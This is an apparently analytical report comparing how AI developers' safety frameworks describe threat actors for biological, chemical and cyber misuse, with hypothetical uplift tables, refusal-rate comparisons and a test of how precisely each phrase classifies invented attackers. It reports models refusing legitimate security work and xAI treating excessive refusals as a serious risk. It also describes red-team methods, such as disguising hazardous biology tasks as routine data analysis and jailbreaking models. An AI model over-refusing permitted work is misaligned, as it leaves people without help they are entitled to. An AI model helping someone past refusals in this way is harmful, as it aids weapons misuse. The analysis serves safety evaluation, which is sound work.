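xAI's main alternative to describing the actor is to describe the attack. It looks for bottlenecks, the critical steps that would normally hold an attacker back, and puts several layers of safeguards around them. In August 2025, xAI listed five for biological and chemical weapons: planning, getting round controls on supplies, obtaining materials, understanding the theory, and carrying out laboratory methods. It chose them with SecureBio, RAND and other specialists. Filters watch for these topics and block the answer, whoever is asking.

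The approach still requires assumptions about the actor, because a bottleneck for one person may be easy for another. Suppose an attacker must complete all three steps of an attack. The table gives hypothetical chances of success without help from an AI model.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 80% | 10% | 50% | 4% |
| Expert | 90% | 90% | 20% | 16% |

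Now suppose a model raises anyone's chance of success on each step to 80%, unless it was already higher. The next table shows the chance of completing the whole attack, depending on where the safeguards block the model's help.

| Steps blocked | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 65% |
| Step 2 | 6% | 65% |
| Step 3 | 32% | 16% |
| Steps 2 and 3 | 4% | 16% |

Blocking step 2 stops most novices but does not hinder experts, who struggle with step 3. A developer that guards only step 2 is therefore assuming that the threat actor is a novice, even if it doesn't say so.

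xAI can reduce the problem by guarding many steps, and its five cover much of the process. But they still fit some attackers better than others. A state weapons programme doesn't need to get round its own country's supply controls, or to do dangerous work in the "unapproved facilities" that xAI mentions. A trained virologist already knows much of the theory. The list is most useful against people outside official institutions who have some gaps in their training, which is not far from Meta's "small cells" of "low or moderate skill actors".

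Guarding every possible step is unrealistic because each blocked topic also hinders legitimate research. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) treats excessive refusals as a risk as serious as helping malicious users. The company therefore has to choose which steps to guard, and the choice depends on which attackers it has in mind.

In both 2025 frameworks, xAI considered the risk from nuclear and radiological weapons acceptable, partly because strict controls on nuclear material would make the model's information hard to act on. Those controls are a strong barrier for a terrorist group, but not for a state that already has the material.

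In December 2025, xAI was still trying to identify enforceable critical steps for cyberattacks. The June framework keeps the bottleneck approach, but it no longer lists the steps for biological and chemical weapons and doesn't add any for cyberattacks.

### What a refusal rate shows about harm

A limit of 1 in 20 (5%) is a useful check on safeguards. If one version of a model answers 2% of restricted questions and the next answers 8% of the same list, something has gone wrong, and the developer can delay the release until it has fixed the problem.

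The rate is less useful as a measure of harm because it counts every answer equally. The 5% of questions that a model answers could be the least dangerous on the list or the most dangerous. An attacker can also ask more than once. If a model had a 5% chance of answering a particular question on each independent attempt, someone who asked 14 times would have about a 51% chance of getting an answer, by the same formula as Meta's pass@10.

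The limit doesn't restrict the model's capabilities, either. On the day xAI published its August framework, its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported biology capabilities that "significantly exceed human expert baselines". For example, one model might answer 4% of an attacker's questions, with each answer adding 20 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success. A weaker model might answer 10%, with each answer adding two points. Only the first model meets the limit, yet it adds an average of 0.8 points per question, compared with 0.2 for the second. The number of points an answer adds also depends on who receives it, and an actor phrase should supply that information.

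Refusal rates also vary greatly with the test. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) covers a general set of single harmful requests, and another AI model judged whether Grok helped. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) adds a much higher figure for AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks that a model carries out as an agent. For Grok 4.6, xAI tested its own sets of weapons questions, and LatchBio, a biology software company, tested disguised tasks.

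| Model | Test | Share not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | Harmful chat requests | 5% to 7% |
| Grok 4.20 | Harmful chat requests | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Harmful tasks for agents | 30% |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI's biological and chemical weapons questions | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | LatchBio's disguised biology tasks | 41% |

None of these results shows whether Grok met the 1-in-20 limit, which applied to a different list. Grok 4.1's 7% is above that limit, but it covers all kinds of harmful requests, so it does not establish a breach.

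LatchBio's result shows that outsiders can test refusals, which the argument for numeric limits depends on. The 46 dangerous tasks in its test look like ordinary research, with the hazard hidden in attached data or mislabelled files. Grok 4.6 did better than the other models tested, and LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model's own reasoning rather than separate filters. Failing to refuse doesn't prove that a model gave dangerous help.

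The gap between 0% and 41% probably comes largely from how well the questioner hides the danger. Someone who can disguise a hazardous experiment as routine data analysis is likely to know more biology than someone who asks openly for a weapon. Each list of questions therefore represents a kind of attacker, and a developer that sets a threshold for refusals has to choose which kind to test against.

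In one mode, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of plain harmful requests but only 2% when testers added a jailbreak. The jailbreak may have made the model more likely to refuse, and at least did not make it more helpful, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of what a more skilled attacker could do.

xAI has continued to present safety through refusals. When it released Grok 4.7 in September 2026, it claimed records on LatchBio's benchmark and on HackerBench for blocking malicious requests, as Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported. HackerBench is xAI's own test. On an earlier version, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use requests and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%. That is a large difference, but without a published limit, a reader can't tell whether 6.9% is low enough.

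## G42, Magic, Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA and later publishers

METR's December 2025 comparison covers five more frameworks. G42 and Magic describe a threat actor in their biological thresholds, while Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no capability thresholds. The table gives the wording that METR reproduces.

| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | "an individual with only introductory biology experience"; no actor for novel weapons | No actor |
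| Magic | "a non-expert malicious actor"; "an expert" for novel threats | "a malicious expert actor"; "a talented Computer Science undergrad level malicious actor" |
| Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA | No capability threshold | No capability threshold |

### G42's beginner

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, launched its framework in February 2025 (Cabral, 2025, *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*). A model reaches the framework's biological threshold by "enabling" a beginner "in developing a biological weapon", for example by giving detailed advice or automating biological processes.

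G42's actor is one of the least skilled in any framework. It is also one of the easier ones to recruit for a study, because G42 specifies the field, the amount of training and the group size. An evaluator could look for people who have taken one first-year biology course, which is close to the minimum in Amazon's biological study. The main doubt is over what counts as "experience". A brewer who has grown yeast for ten years may never have taken a course, but has more practical skill than most first-year students.

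G42's threshold uses the phrase "enabling an individual … in developing", which could mean that the beginner must end up with a weapon or only that the model helps along the way. The looser reading requires a less capable model. METR writes that current language models can already give detailed advice relevant to creating a biological weapon, so many models may already have crossed the threshold on that reading. The stricter reading is more plausible because the looser one would make the beginner's skill level almost irrelevant.

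G42's threshold also requires only that the actor develop the weapon, while Anthropic's and Amazon's require the actor to deploy it too. If a beginner with a model had a 30% chance of making a weapon and then a 20% chance of releasing it successfully, the chance of doing both would be 6%. G42's threshold depends on the 30% and the other two on the 6%, so G42's choice of a beginner may be less permissive than it looks.

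The second way a model can reach the threshold is by facilitating the design of novel weapons "with substantially greater potential for damage". G42 names no actor here. One reason to leave the actor out is that a design is equally dangerous whoever asked for it. But without an actor, a model that slightly speeds up a leading laboratory might count as "facilitating" the design. G42 is also concerned about biological design tools, which are models specialised for biology, and acknowledges that there is less research on how to evaluate them.

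For cyberattacks, G42 describes a model that automates powerful operations against "unsecured or secured targets" and could cause critical damage. "Unsecured or secured" covers every possible target, whereas OpenAI requires targets to be reasonably well defended. An evaluator would have to rely on the words "powerful" and "critical", and G42 gives no number or example for either.

On its website, G42 shortens the biological threshold to "potential misuse in biological weapon development" and the cyber threshold to "enabling automated cyberattacks". This summary omits the beginner, so someone who read only the summary would not know that G42 had specified a threat actor.

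### Magic's non-expert and expert

Magic's biological threshold covers expert-level guidance that makes weapons more accessible or more severe. Magic considers weapons more accessible if a non-expert can synthesise "a viable pandemic agent", and more severe if an expert can synthesise "a novel biological threat". OpenAI and Microsoft pair actors with weapons in much the same way.

Magic is more specific than G42 about the kind of weapon a beginner could make. Anthrax is a biological weapon but doesn't normally spread from person to person, so a model that enabled a beginner to make it could cross G42's threshold without crossing this part of Magic's. Magic also leaves out deployment, but this omission matters less for a pandemic agent because an infectious disease can spread without much skill from the attacker.

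"Non-expert" has the same weakness as Amazon's "non-subject matter expert", since it could mean a shopkeeper or a chemist. "Malicious" applies only to the non-expert. On a literal reading, a model would also cross the threshold if it enabled a well-meaning vaccine researcher to create a novel threat. The wording may be accidental, but it covers careless scientists, whom most actor phrases exclude.

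Magic's cyber wording is much more detailed. It describes three results:

- A malicious expert's cost of finding new zero-days, or of breaking critical infrastructure, falls at least tenfold.
- The model gives access to classified information from a major government that was previously out of reach.
- An actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure.

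Magic separates these with semicolons and doesn't say whether a model must achieve one or all of them. Requiring only one is the more natural reading, because if all three were necessary, a model that let undergraduates damage a power grid might not qualify.

The tenfold test can capture a model's help to experts, even when they have little room to improve their chance of success. In an invented example, an expert hacker can already find a zero-day for $200,000. The model barely affects whether the hacker succeeds, but it lowers the cost to $20,000, so the hacker can find 50 flaws instead of five on a $1 million budget. A threshold based on the chance of success would miss most of that change.

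Magic's undergraduate has a student's skill and a company's budget. The combination is odd but useful, because it tests whether computing power can replace expertise, and a criminal group could have the money without the skill. As computing gets cheaper, $1 million will buy more attempts, so the same description will fit a stronger attacker in a few years. Magic gives no figure for "substantial" here, so it could mean 10% or 60%.

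Magic calls these levels "illustrative". It includes biological weapons only as a potential concern, and commits to developing detailed evaluations with experts before it deploys frontier coding models. METR also notes that Magic relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks, as xAI did in 2025. Benchmarks can complement descriptions of threat actors, because a benchmark gives evaluators a score they can check and the description explains which danger the score is supposed to indicate.

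### Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA

Naver is a South Korean internet company, Cohere is a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, and NVIDIA develops models as well as chips. METR summarises the risks in their frameworks as follows.

| Developer | How it groups risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Naver | Loss of control; misuse | Biochemical weapons |
| Cohere | Malicious use; harmful outputs | Malware and child sexual exploitation; illegal discrimination and insecure code |
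| NVIDIA | By the model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy | Cyber offence, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation, unlawful discrimination at scale |

Naver's "misuse" implies that someone is misusing the model, but METR quotes no description of that person. Naver also considers a system's purpose, which can partly indicate who might misuse it. If a developer gives a chemistry tool only to approved laboratories, its main concerns are a dishonest employee or a stolen account, and the skill of the general public matters much less. Considering purpose doesn't help with a general chatbot, because its intended use is almost anything.

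NVIDIA's framework also considers intended use, but this describes the customer, who may not be the attacker. A model intended for designing medicines could be useful to a poisoner, and the label "pharmaceutical research" doesn't indicate how much chemistry the poisoner knows. The model's autonomy is more informative because it indicates how much of the work the poisoner would still have to do.

According to METR, Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular domains as well as catastrophic ones. Cohere's examples are all harms that happen today. There is a good case for focusing on these, especially for a company with business customers. Malware and discrimination leave evidence, such as police reports and court cases, so a developer can estimate how likely they are and check whether its safeguards work. A bank is also much more likely to be harmed by insecure code than to employ someone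 who is trying to make a bioweapon.

Describing the threat actor would add little to half of the items on Cohere's list. A loan officer who uses a model honestly can still break discrimination law, and a programmer who accepts insecure code usually means no harm. The description would be more useful for malware, because professional criminals already write their own and the added danger depends largely on whether the model helps people who can't.

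Frameworks that weigh the likelihood of harm, as Cohere's does, still need assumptions about these people. Likelihood is a familiar idea in risk management, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) adapted their criteria for assessing safety frameworks from established practice in other high-risk industries. For misuse, the calculation for each group of attackers is:

extra successful attacks = number of attempts × increase in the chance of success

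The next table applies it to a year of invented malware attacks.

| | Attempts | Success without the model | Success with the model | Extra successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 200 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8 |
| Experts | 4 | 20% | 30% | 0.4 |

The model raises experts' chance of success by ten percentage points and beginners' by less than half a point, but beginners account for twice as many extra attacks because they make many more attempts. An assessor who considered only experts would miss most of the harm. Uplift studies cannot measure the number of attempts.

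A developer can estimate the likelihood of malware attacks from past ones. But there have been very few attacks with biochemical weapons, which Naver's framework covers, so an estimate of their likelihood would be mostly guesswork.

METR finds that Naver's framework includes conditions for halting deployment and NVIDIA's includes conditions for halting development, while Cohere's includes neither. Naver's and NVIDIA's frameworks lack capability thresholds, which makes it harder for outsiders to predict when either company would stop.

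### The signatories without a framework

Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments still had no safety framework on METR's December 2025 list. The clearest later evidence concerns Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute, whose index uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, says Z.ai has "no published framework".

It recommends that Mistral AI publish "a full safety framework" but doesn't say that Mistral has none, so Mistral may have published something partial. It gives Mistral an F for safety frameworks, the same grade as DeepSeek, which it says has no framework. It doesn't grade 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute, so METR's list is still the better evidence for those four.

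Mistral objected to the index, which ranked it last of nine companies. According to AFP's July 2026 news report *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, Mistral said that it complies with the EU's AI Act and that the method penalises open-weight models, which users can download and modify. It argued that the companies using such models decide how to deploy them and can build the safety controls their circumstances require.

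That is reasonable for a hospital or a bank, but it doesn't work for threat actors, who have no reason to add controls and can remove the ones that come with the model. Open weights don't explain last place either, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release many open-weight models and all ranked higher. As for the AI Act, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are supposed to define measurable risk tiers, but a company can do that without describing the people who might misuse its model.

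On 6 October 2026, Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 and promised the weights by the end of the month. The company reports that the model solves 93% of Cybench challenges. Before releasing the weights, Mistral is testing the model with security companies, vetted partners and state authorities, who get a version with less moderation and more cyber capability.

Mistral writes in its announcement that threat actors increasingly jailbreak closed models, and that defenders need equally capable models that won't refuse legitimate work. On one test of reproducing a real software flaw and then fixing it, Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused.

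The argument is strongest for skilled attackers. If they can already get past a closed model's refusals, an open model adds less to what they can do, and defenders gain a tool they lacked. The argument is weaker for people who can't jailbreak a closed model, because an open one could give them help they couldn't get before. The model's size offers some protection, since few amateurs could run a trillion-parameter model on their own computers, but they could pay a hosting service that has removed the safeguards. Mistral's term "threat actors" covers both groups, so the announcement doesn't show which the company has considered.

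In August 2026, Z.ai similarly held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for about two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model had scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on well-defended software, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks.

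The two-week delay gives defenders a head start, and Z.ai deserves credit for publishing the scores that justified it. But a developer can't recall weights after releasing them, so it's important to know what result would have led Z.ai to withhold them. Outsiders can't know this because Z.ai hasn't published a threshold.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI have written a framework together, though neither signed the Seoul commitments. It makes the "threat source" a separate part of the analysis, alongside the deployment environment and the model's capabilities. The term is broader than "threat actor" because the source of a threat doesn't have to be a person.

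Most descriptions of threat actors in other frameworks combine a capability and a person in one sentence. Separating them lets an assessor test a capability once and then consider what different sources could do with it. The next table separates them for a hypothetical model that gives accurate instructions for growing a dangerous virus.

| Threat source | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|
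| A person with no training | Laboratory skill, equipment and materials |
| A virologist with no laboratory | Equipment and materials |
| A state weapons programme | Very little, but it may already know the method |
| The model itself, connected to automated laboratory equipment | Materials and any human checks |

If automated laboratories became cheap to rent, the assessor could update the first two rows without testing the model again. However, the entry under a separate heading can still be vague. An assessor could formally complete the analysis by writing "malicious users" under "threat source", but evaluators would learn no more from that than from xAI's "bad actor".

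The technical reports that apply the framework focus more on what models can do than on who might misuse them. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), Shanghai AI Lab first measured models' general abilities, such as coding, and then assessed the models in seven risk areas against yellow and red lines.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report in February 2026 because AI models were progressing rapidly. New models are a good reason to repeat capability tests, but a threat source can change even when the models don't, for instance when a terrorist group recruits its first trained biologist.

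## Whether the later frameworks are more or less precise

An actor phrase is precise if two informed readers would agree on whether a given person fits it. Informed readers here understand the subject and have read the framework, but can't see the developer's internal test plans. If they often disagree, two evaluators could recruit different volunteers, test the same model and reach opposite results without either making a mistake.

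A phrase's precision is separate from its strictness, meaning how low a skill level it sets. "A person who has never studied science" is fairly precise and sets a very low level. "A person with a doctorate in virology" is just as precise but sets a high one. "A moderately capable scientist" falls between them in skill level and is much vaguer than either.

Precision is also different from completeness, which is how many details a phrase includes. "A fairly skilled, reasonably well-funded, smallish group" covers skill, resources and group size, but readers could interpret all three differently.

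### Six people who want a biological weapon

The test uses one phrase from each of eight frameworks. If a framework has several levels, the phrase comes from the first level at which help with a known weapon requires stronger safeguards.

| Developer and level | Actor phrase | Details included |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Skill, with an anchor |
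| OpenAI, Tier 2 | "novice actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)" | Skill |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | "low to medium resourced actors" | Resources |
| Microsoft, High | "medium-skilled actor" ("e.g., STEM education") | Skill, with an anchor |
| Amazon | "non-subject matter expert" | Skill |
| Meta, CB 1 | "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" | Skill and group size |
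| G42 | "an individual with only introductory biology experience" | Skill, field and group size |
| xAI | "malicious actors" | Intent |

G42's wording comes from METR. xAI's comes from its June 2026 framework, in which no threshold depends on it.

The six people are:

- a school-leaver who passed exams in biology and chemistry at 18 and has studied no science since
- a civil engineering graduate who last studied biology at school
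- a biology graduate with a bachelor's degree
- a chemist with a doctorate who last studied biology at school
- a virologist with a doctorate
- a state team of 20 scientists with $20 million.

All of them want to make a known biological weapon. Apart from the state team, each has $5,000 and works alone, or with partners of the same background if the phrase requires a group. "In" means the phrase includes the person, "Out" means it excludes them, and "Undecided" means informed readers could reasonably disagree.

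| | School-leaver | Engineer | Biology graduate | Chemist | Virologist | State team | Undecided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Out | In | In | Undecided | Out | Out | 1 |
| OpenAI | Undecided | Undecided | In | Undecided | Out | Out | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | In | In | In | In | In | Undecided | 1 |
| Microsoft | Undecided | In | In | Undecided | Out | Out | 2 |
| Amazon | In | In | Undecided | Undecided | Out | Out | 2 |
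| Meta | In | In | In | Undecided | Out | Out | 1 |
| G42 | In | In | Out | Undecided | Out | Out | 1 |
| xAI | In | In | In | In | In | In | 0 |

No developer has published marks like these. They are one interpretation of the published words, and another reader would change some of them.

The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks have five undecided cases out of 18, or 28%. The later frameworks have six out of 30, or 20%. xAI's framework makes the later group look more precise than it is, because its phrase includes everyone with bad intentions and so leaves no cases undecided. Without xAI, the later figure is 25%.

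That difference is too small to mean anything, and changing a few marks would reverse it. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree only as an example ("e.g."), so a reader might mark the school-leaver as undecided. Another reader might take Meta's "small cells" literally and doubt whether it covers the school-leaver, the engineer or the biology graduate working alone. With both changes, the figures become 33% for the three earlier frameworks and 38% for the later ones, excluding xAI's.

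The later frameworks are about as precise as the earlier ones. Precision varies more between individual companies than between the two groups.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also found differences between companies, with scores on 65 weighted criteria ranging from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. These scores cover whole frameworks, so they don't measure how precisely each one describes threat actors.

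### The disputed cases

Six of the eleven undecided cases involve the chemist. The phrases do not specify whether "skill" means general scientific ability or knowledge of the science behind a particular weapon.

| Developer | Reason to include the chemist | Reason to exclude the chemist |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Knows less biology than a biology undergraduate | A doctorate is more than a "basic" background |
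| OpenAI | Is a novice at growing viruses | Is not a novice at laboratory work |
| Microsoft | Has a STEM education | May be an "expert" with a doctorate in a related field |
| Amazon | Isn't an expert on biological weapons | May be an expert on chemical weapons, which the same threshold covers |
| Meta | Has little skill in biology | Has a lot of skill in chemistry, and CB 1 also covers chemical weapons |
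| G42 | Has only introductory training in biology | Has years of laboratory experience that a beginner lacks |

A physicist would be easier to place, because physics is further from the science behind biological weapons.

The uncertainty is most problematic for Microsoft, because it rates a model High for giving a medium-skilled chemist meaningful help with a known weapon but assigns no level above Medium for giving an expert the same help.

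Developers could settle most of these cases by describing the actor's training "in the science behind the weapon". The chemist would then count as a beginner when the weapon is a virus and an expert when it is a nerve agent. G42 comes closest by specifying biology, but its threshold covers only biological weapons, so it didn't have to deal with several sciences.

OpenAI has the most undecided cases because its definition of "novice" depends on two vague words. "Relevant" makes it unclear whether the engineer counts as a novice, and "basic" does the same for the school-leaver. Someone who passed a biology exam at 18 has some relevant knowledge, but many readers wouldn't call that a technical background. Anthropic's example of a degree makes the required level clearer.

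OpenAI's threshold has other ambiguities. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, AI Lab Watch complains that it isn't clear which capability the High level for biology and chemistry concerns. OpenAI could address both problems in the rewrite that Constantin reported.

Microsoft's "STEM education" could include a school-leaver who studied two sciences to 18. But Microsoft also describes a "low-skilled" actor, and if that category excludes the school-leaver, it seems to cover only people who failed or avoided science.

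It is hard to tell whether Amazon's description covers someone with a bachelor's degree in biology. Most people wouldn't call such a person an expert on biological weapons, which is a reason to include them. But Amazon's July 2026 study excluded people who had finished a biology degree.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, the state team is the one that is hard to classify, because twenty million dollars is a lot of money for a terrorist cell but a small budget for a government weapons programme. Anthropic's policy used to refer to "moderately resourced state programs", so at least one developer has considered some states to have medium resources.

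Readers could also disagree about whether Anthropic's phrase covers the virologist, since someone with a doctorate in virology also has an undergraduate degree. Read very literally, the phrase would include every scientist in the world, but the word "basic" makes this reading implausible. An earlier document, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), also counts against it. An appendix summarizes Anthropic's threshold as assuming attackers with funding and up to a year, but "no initial specialized expertise".

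### What the count leaves out

A phrase can do well in this test just by being broad, because readers disagree about people near the limits of a description, and a broad description has fewer limits. Meta defines neither word in "low or moderate skill", but the phrase has only an upper limit, so readers don't have to agree on whether the engineer's skill is low or moderate. Microsoft's "medium-skilled" also has a lower limit, so readers can disagree at both ends.

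xAI is the extreme case. "Malicious actors" produces no disagreement because everyone in the test has malicious intent. But an evaluator couldn't use it to choose between a school-leaver and a virologist for an uplift trial.

The result also depends on which people are in the test. Five of the six have the same budget and different educations, which makes them easy to classify under Google DeepMind's phrase. If the test instead used four biology graduates with $5,000, $500,000, $5 million and $50 million, the phrases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft would cover all four, since they don't limit the actor's resources. Google DeepMind's phrase would clearly cover the poorest and probably exclude the richest, but readers could disagree about the two in between, so it would have the most undecided cases of the four phrases.

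A more detailed phrase isn't always more precise, because readers can disagree about each added detail. Meta's phrase is more complete than Amazon's because it includes group size, but it also raises questions that Amazon's doesn't, such as whether one person can be a cell.

Developers may have reasons to be imprecise. Meta writes that it is withholding full details of the steps in its threat scenarios, and of the capabilities they require, while it works out how to balance transparency with security. Security is a good reason to withhold those details, which could help someone make a weapon, but a weaker reason to leave the actor undefined, since defining a "moderate skill actor" as, for example, someone with a biology degree and $50,000 wouldn't teach anyone how to grow a virus.

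A better defence of loose wording is that it may cover new kinds of threat actor without a revision. Meta expects that such actors may come into scope as threats change. But companies already revise their frameworks regularly, so they could update precise wording at the same time.

### Where developers mean different people

Some of the differences in the table have nothing to do with vagueness. The wording is clear, and the developers have chosen different people.

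**Education or resources.** Google DeepMind includes the poor virologist, whom every other developer in the table except xAI excludes. Its phrase and Anthropic's agree only on the engineer and the biology graduate, who have some scientific training and little money. The two companies disagree outright about the virologist and the school-leaver.

Whether an actor lacks money or education affects what an evaluator should measure, because a model could be good at helping with one and bad at helping with the other. If the actor is poor, the evaluator should check whether the model can suggest cheaper equipment or a way to work without a laboratory. If the actor is uneducated, it's more important to check whether the model explains things clearly and notices beginners' mistakes.

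For known weapons, Microsoft has a separate Critical level for models that help low-skilled people, those below the level of a STEM education. None of the other developers has a second, lower skill level for the same kind of weapon. This lets Microsoft strengthen its safeguards again when a model becomes useful to almost anyone, whereas Anthropic's framework doesn't distinguish a model that helps graduates from one that helps everybody.

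The drawback is that Microsoft has another boundary to explain. It is unclear whether the school-leaver qualifies at either High or Critical, because the line between low and medium skill falls in the middle of secondary education. An example of "low-skilled", such as "no science education after 16", would settle the case at both levels.

Meta's framework refers to small cells, which are groups, while G42's describes "an individual". On a strict reading, the two frameworks therefore have no threat actor in common, even though both are concerned with people with little training. Anthropic avoids this problem by writing "individuals or groups".

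Groups are also hard to classify when their members have different skills. In a cell of two school-leavers and a virologist, most members have low skill, but the virologist could do the hardest work, so the group as a whole may be highly skilled. Meta would probably have to treat it as a high-skilled group, but Meta's higher outcomes require resources that the cell doesn't have. Anthropic's phrase "groups with basic technical backgrounds" has a similar problem. A simple rule would be to classify a group by its most skilled member.

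Amazon and Meta both define their actors mainly by an upper limit, so they include everyone who isn't an expert, even people with no education beyond school, whom Anthropic excludes. If Amazon's threshold concerns a typical non-expert, this broader definition doesn't make it more cautious, because a typical non-expert is harder to help than a science graduate.

The coursework limits in Amazon's later uplift study are far more precise than the framework. The limits for biological weapons clearly exclude all six people in the table. The school-leaver, the engineer and the chemist have never taken a college biology course, while the biology graduate, the virologist and the state team have too much training.

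The phrase in Amazon's framework clearly includes two of the same people. So a precise definition is possible, but Amazon's covers a much smaller group than a reader of the framework would expect. If Amazon adopted the definition in its framework, it would have to decide whether it means to exclude a chemist who takes up virology.

### The Frontier Model Forum's single threshold

The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, wrote in May 2025 that published biosafety thresholds typically contain "slight variations on the same core capability or outcome-based threshold". In the Forum's version, a model meets the threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this the "non-expert uplift" threshold and treats it as an emerging consensus.

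The Forum drew on the frameworks of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For these six, the table supports much of its claim. Amazon's case is undecided, but the other five clearly include the biology graduate. None of the six excludes the engineer, and five exclude the virologist. A model that allowed ordinary biology graduates to make a known biological weapon would concern all six companies.

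The consensus also gives companies a common starting point for sharing test methods, and several of them can use the evidence from a trial that recruits biology students. The Forum intends the threshold mainly to prompt further assessment or safeguards, because advice from a model may not be enough to overcome practical obstacles such as getting into a laboratory. A rough description may be good enough for that purpose.

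The claim holds less well for people at either end of the scale. Three of the six members include school-leavers, one excludes them, and two use wording that leaves this unclear. The difference matters because a model must be much more capable to guide someone with school biology through a weapons project than to guide a biology graduate.

Google DeepMind fits the claim least well. When the Forum wrote its brief, the company's threshold referred to "a low-resourced actor" and didn't mention expertise. The Forum could include it because the Forum's longer description covers any reduction in the "expertise, resources, or time" that low-skill actors need, but Google DeepMind doesn't require its actor to have low skill.

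Google DeepMind has since changed the phrase to "low to medium resourced actors". The old phrase clearly excluded the state team with $20 million, so the new one is less precise as well as broader.

The Forum also treats several descriptions as equivalent, including "limited scientific expertise", "non-expert" and "low-skilled". They differ in Microsoft's framework, where a STEM graduate may have limited scientific expertise but still counts as medium-skilled. The Forum quotes Microsoft's Medium, High and Critical levels in its appendix without specifying which is the consensus threshold.

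The Forum's phrase does no better in the six-person test than those of its members. "Limited scientific expertise" includes the school-leaver and probably the engineer, and excludes the virologist and the state team. It is unclear whether it includes the biology graduate and the chemist, so it leaves two cases undecided, the same number as Amazon's and Microsoft's phrases.

The Forum partly recognises these limits in its own brief, which describes agreement about the general danger but not about most of the details. It says that "full consensus" exists only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors, and that some frameworks distinguish people with no scientific background from those with a general STEM background or an advanced biology degree. It adds that developers haven't agreed what "significant" uplift means or which baseline to use.

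Frameworks outside the Forum's sample vary more. G42 clearly excludes the biology graduate, whom five of the six members clearly include. xAI's refusal limit didn't involve uplift to a particular person.

Regulators haven't supplied a common phrase either. In the passages METR reproduces, the EU's Code of Practice describes the danger partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". This phrase includes everyone in the six-person test, as xAI's does. California's law refers to "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon, without specifying who receives it.

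This wording may be sensible for a law that has to cover many kinds of model and company, but a developer could comply with it without becoming more precise. OpenAI's general description of CBRN risk is almost identical to the Code's, but OpenAI keeps its own definition of a novice for the tier. If other developers used only the general description, evaluators would not know what kind of person to test.

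### A shorter test for cyberattacks

Only three of the eight frameworks in the weapons test describe a human attacker in a cyber threshold. Magic's makes a fourth phrase to compare. The next table applies them to four invented attackers:

- a beginner who can't program
- a computer science graduate with top marks who has never studied security
- a professional security tester who works alone
- a professional ransomware gang with 30 members.

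Each has whatever money and time the phrase requires. The marks are again one reading of the published words.

| Developer and phrase | Beginner | Graduate | Professional | Gang | Undecided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 2: "small organizations" | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | In | 3 |
| Microsoft, High: "low-to-medium skilled" | Undecided | In | Out | Out | 1 |
| Amazon: "moderately skilled", with an undergraduate-level example | Out | Undecided | Out | Out | 1 |
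| Magic: "talented Computer Science undergrad level" | Out | In | Out | Out | 0 |

OpenAI's three undecided cases in this test all depend on whether one person can count as a small organisation. OpenAI could settle all three by writing "individuals or small organizations".

It is unclear whether a beginner fits Microsoft's description, because "low-to-medium" may or may not include the low end. A graduate who lacks an "undergraduate level understanding" of offensive operations may or may not be moderately skilled under Amazon's framework, depending on how much general programming ability counts.

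Magic's phrase settles every case, but only because the graduate is clearly talented. It would be unclear whether the phrase covers an average student. Magic has a separate test for help to "a malicious expert actor", which would cover the professional and the gang.

On cyber, the later frameworks are more precise than the three earlier ones. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's don't describe a human attacker, and OpenAI's newer framework has the least precise of the four phrases. However, the sample is very small, and the Meta, G42 and xAI frameworks don't describe a human attacker in a threshold either.

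### Agreement about cyber thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) describes two core thresholds. One is again non-expert uplift, where a model significantly helps people with limited cybersecurity expertise conduct sophisticated attacks. The other is the autonomous attack, where an AI system carries out a whole attack without human intervention.

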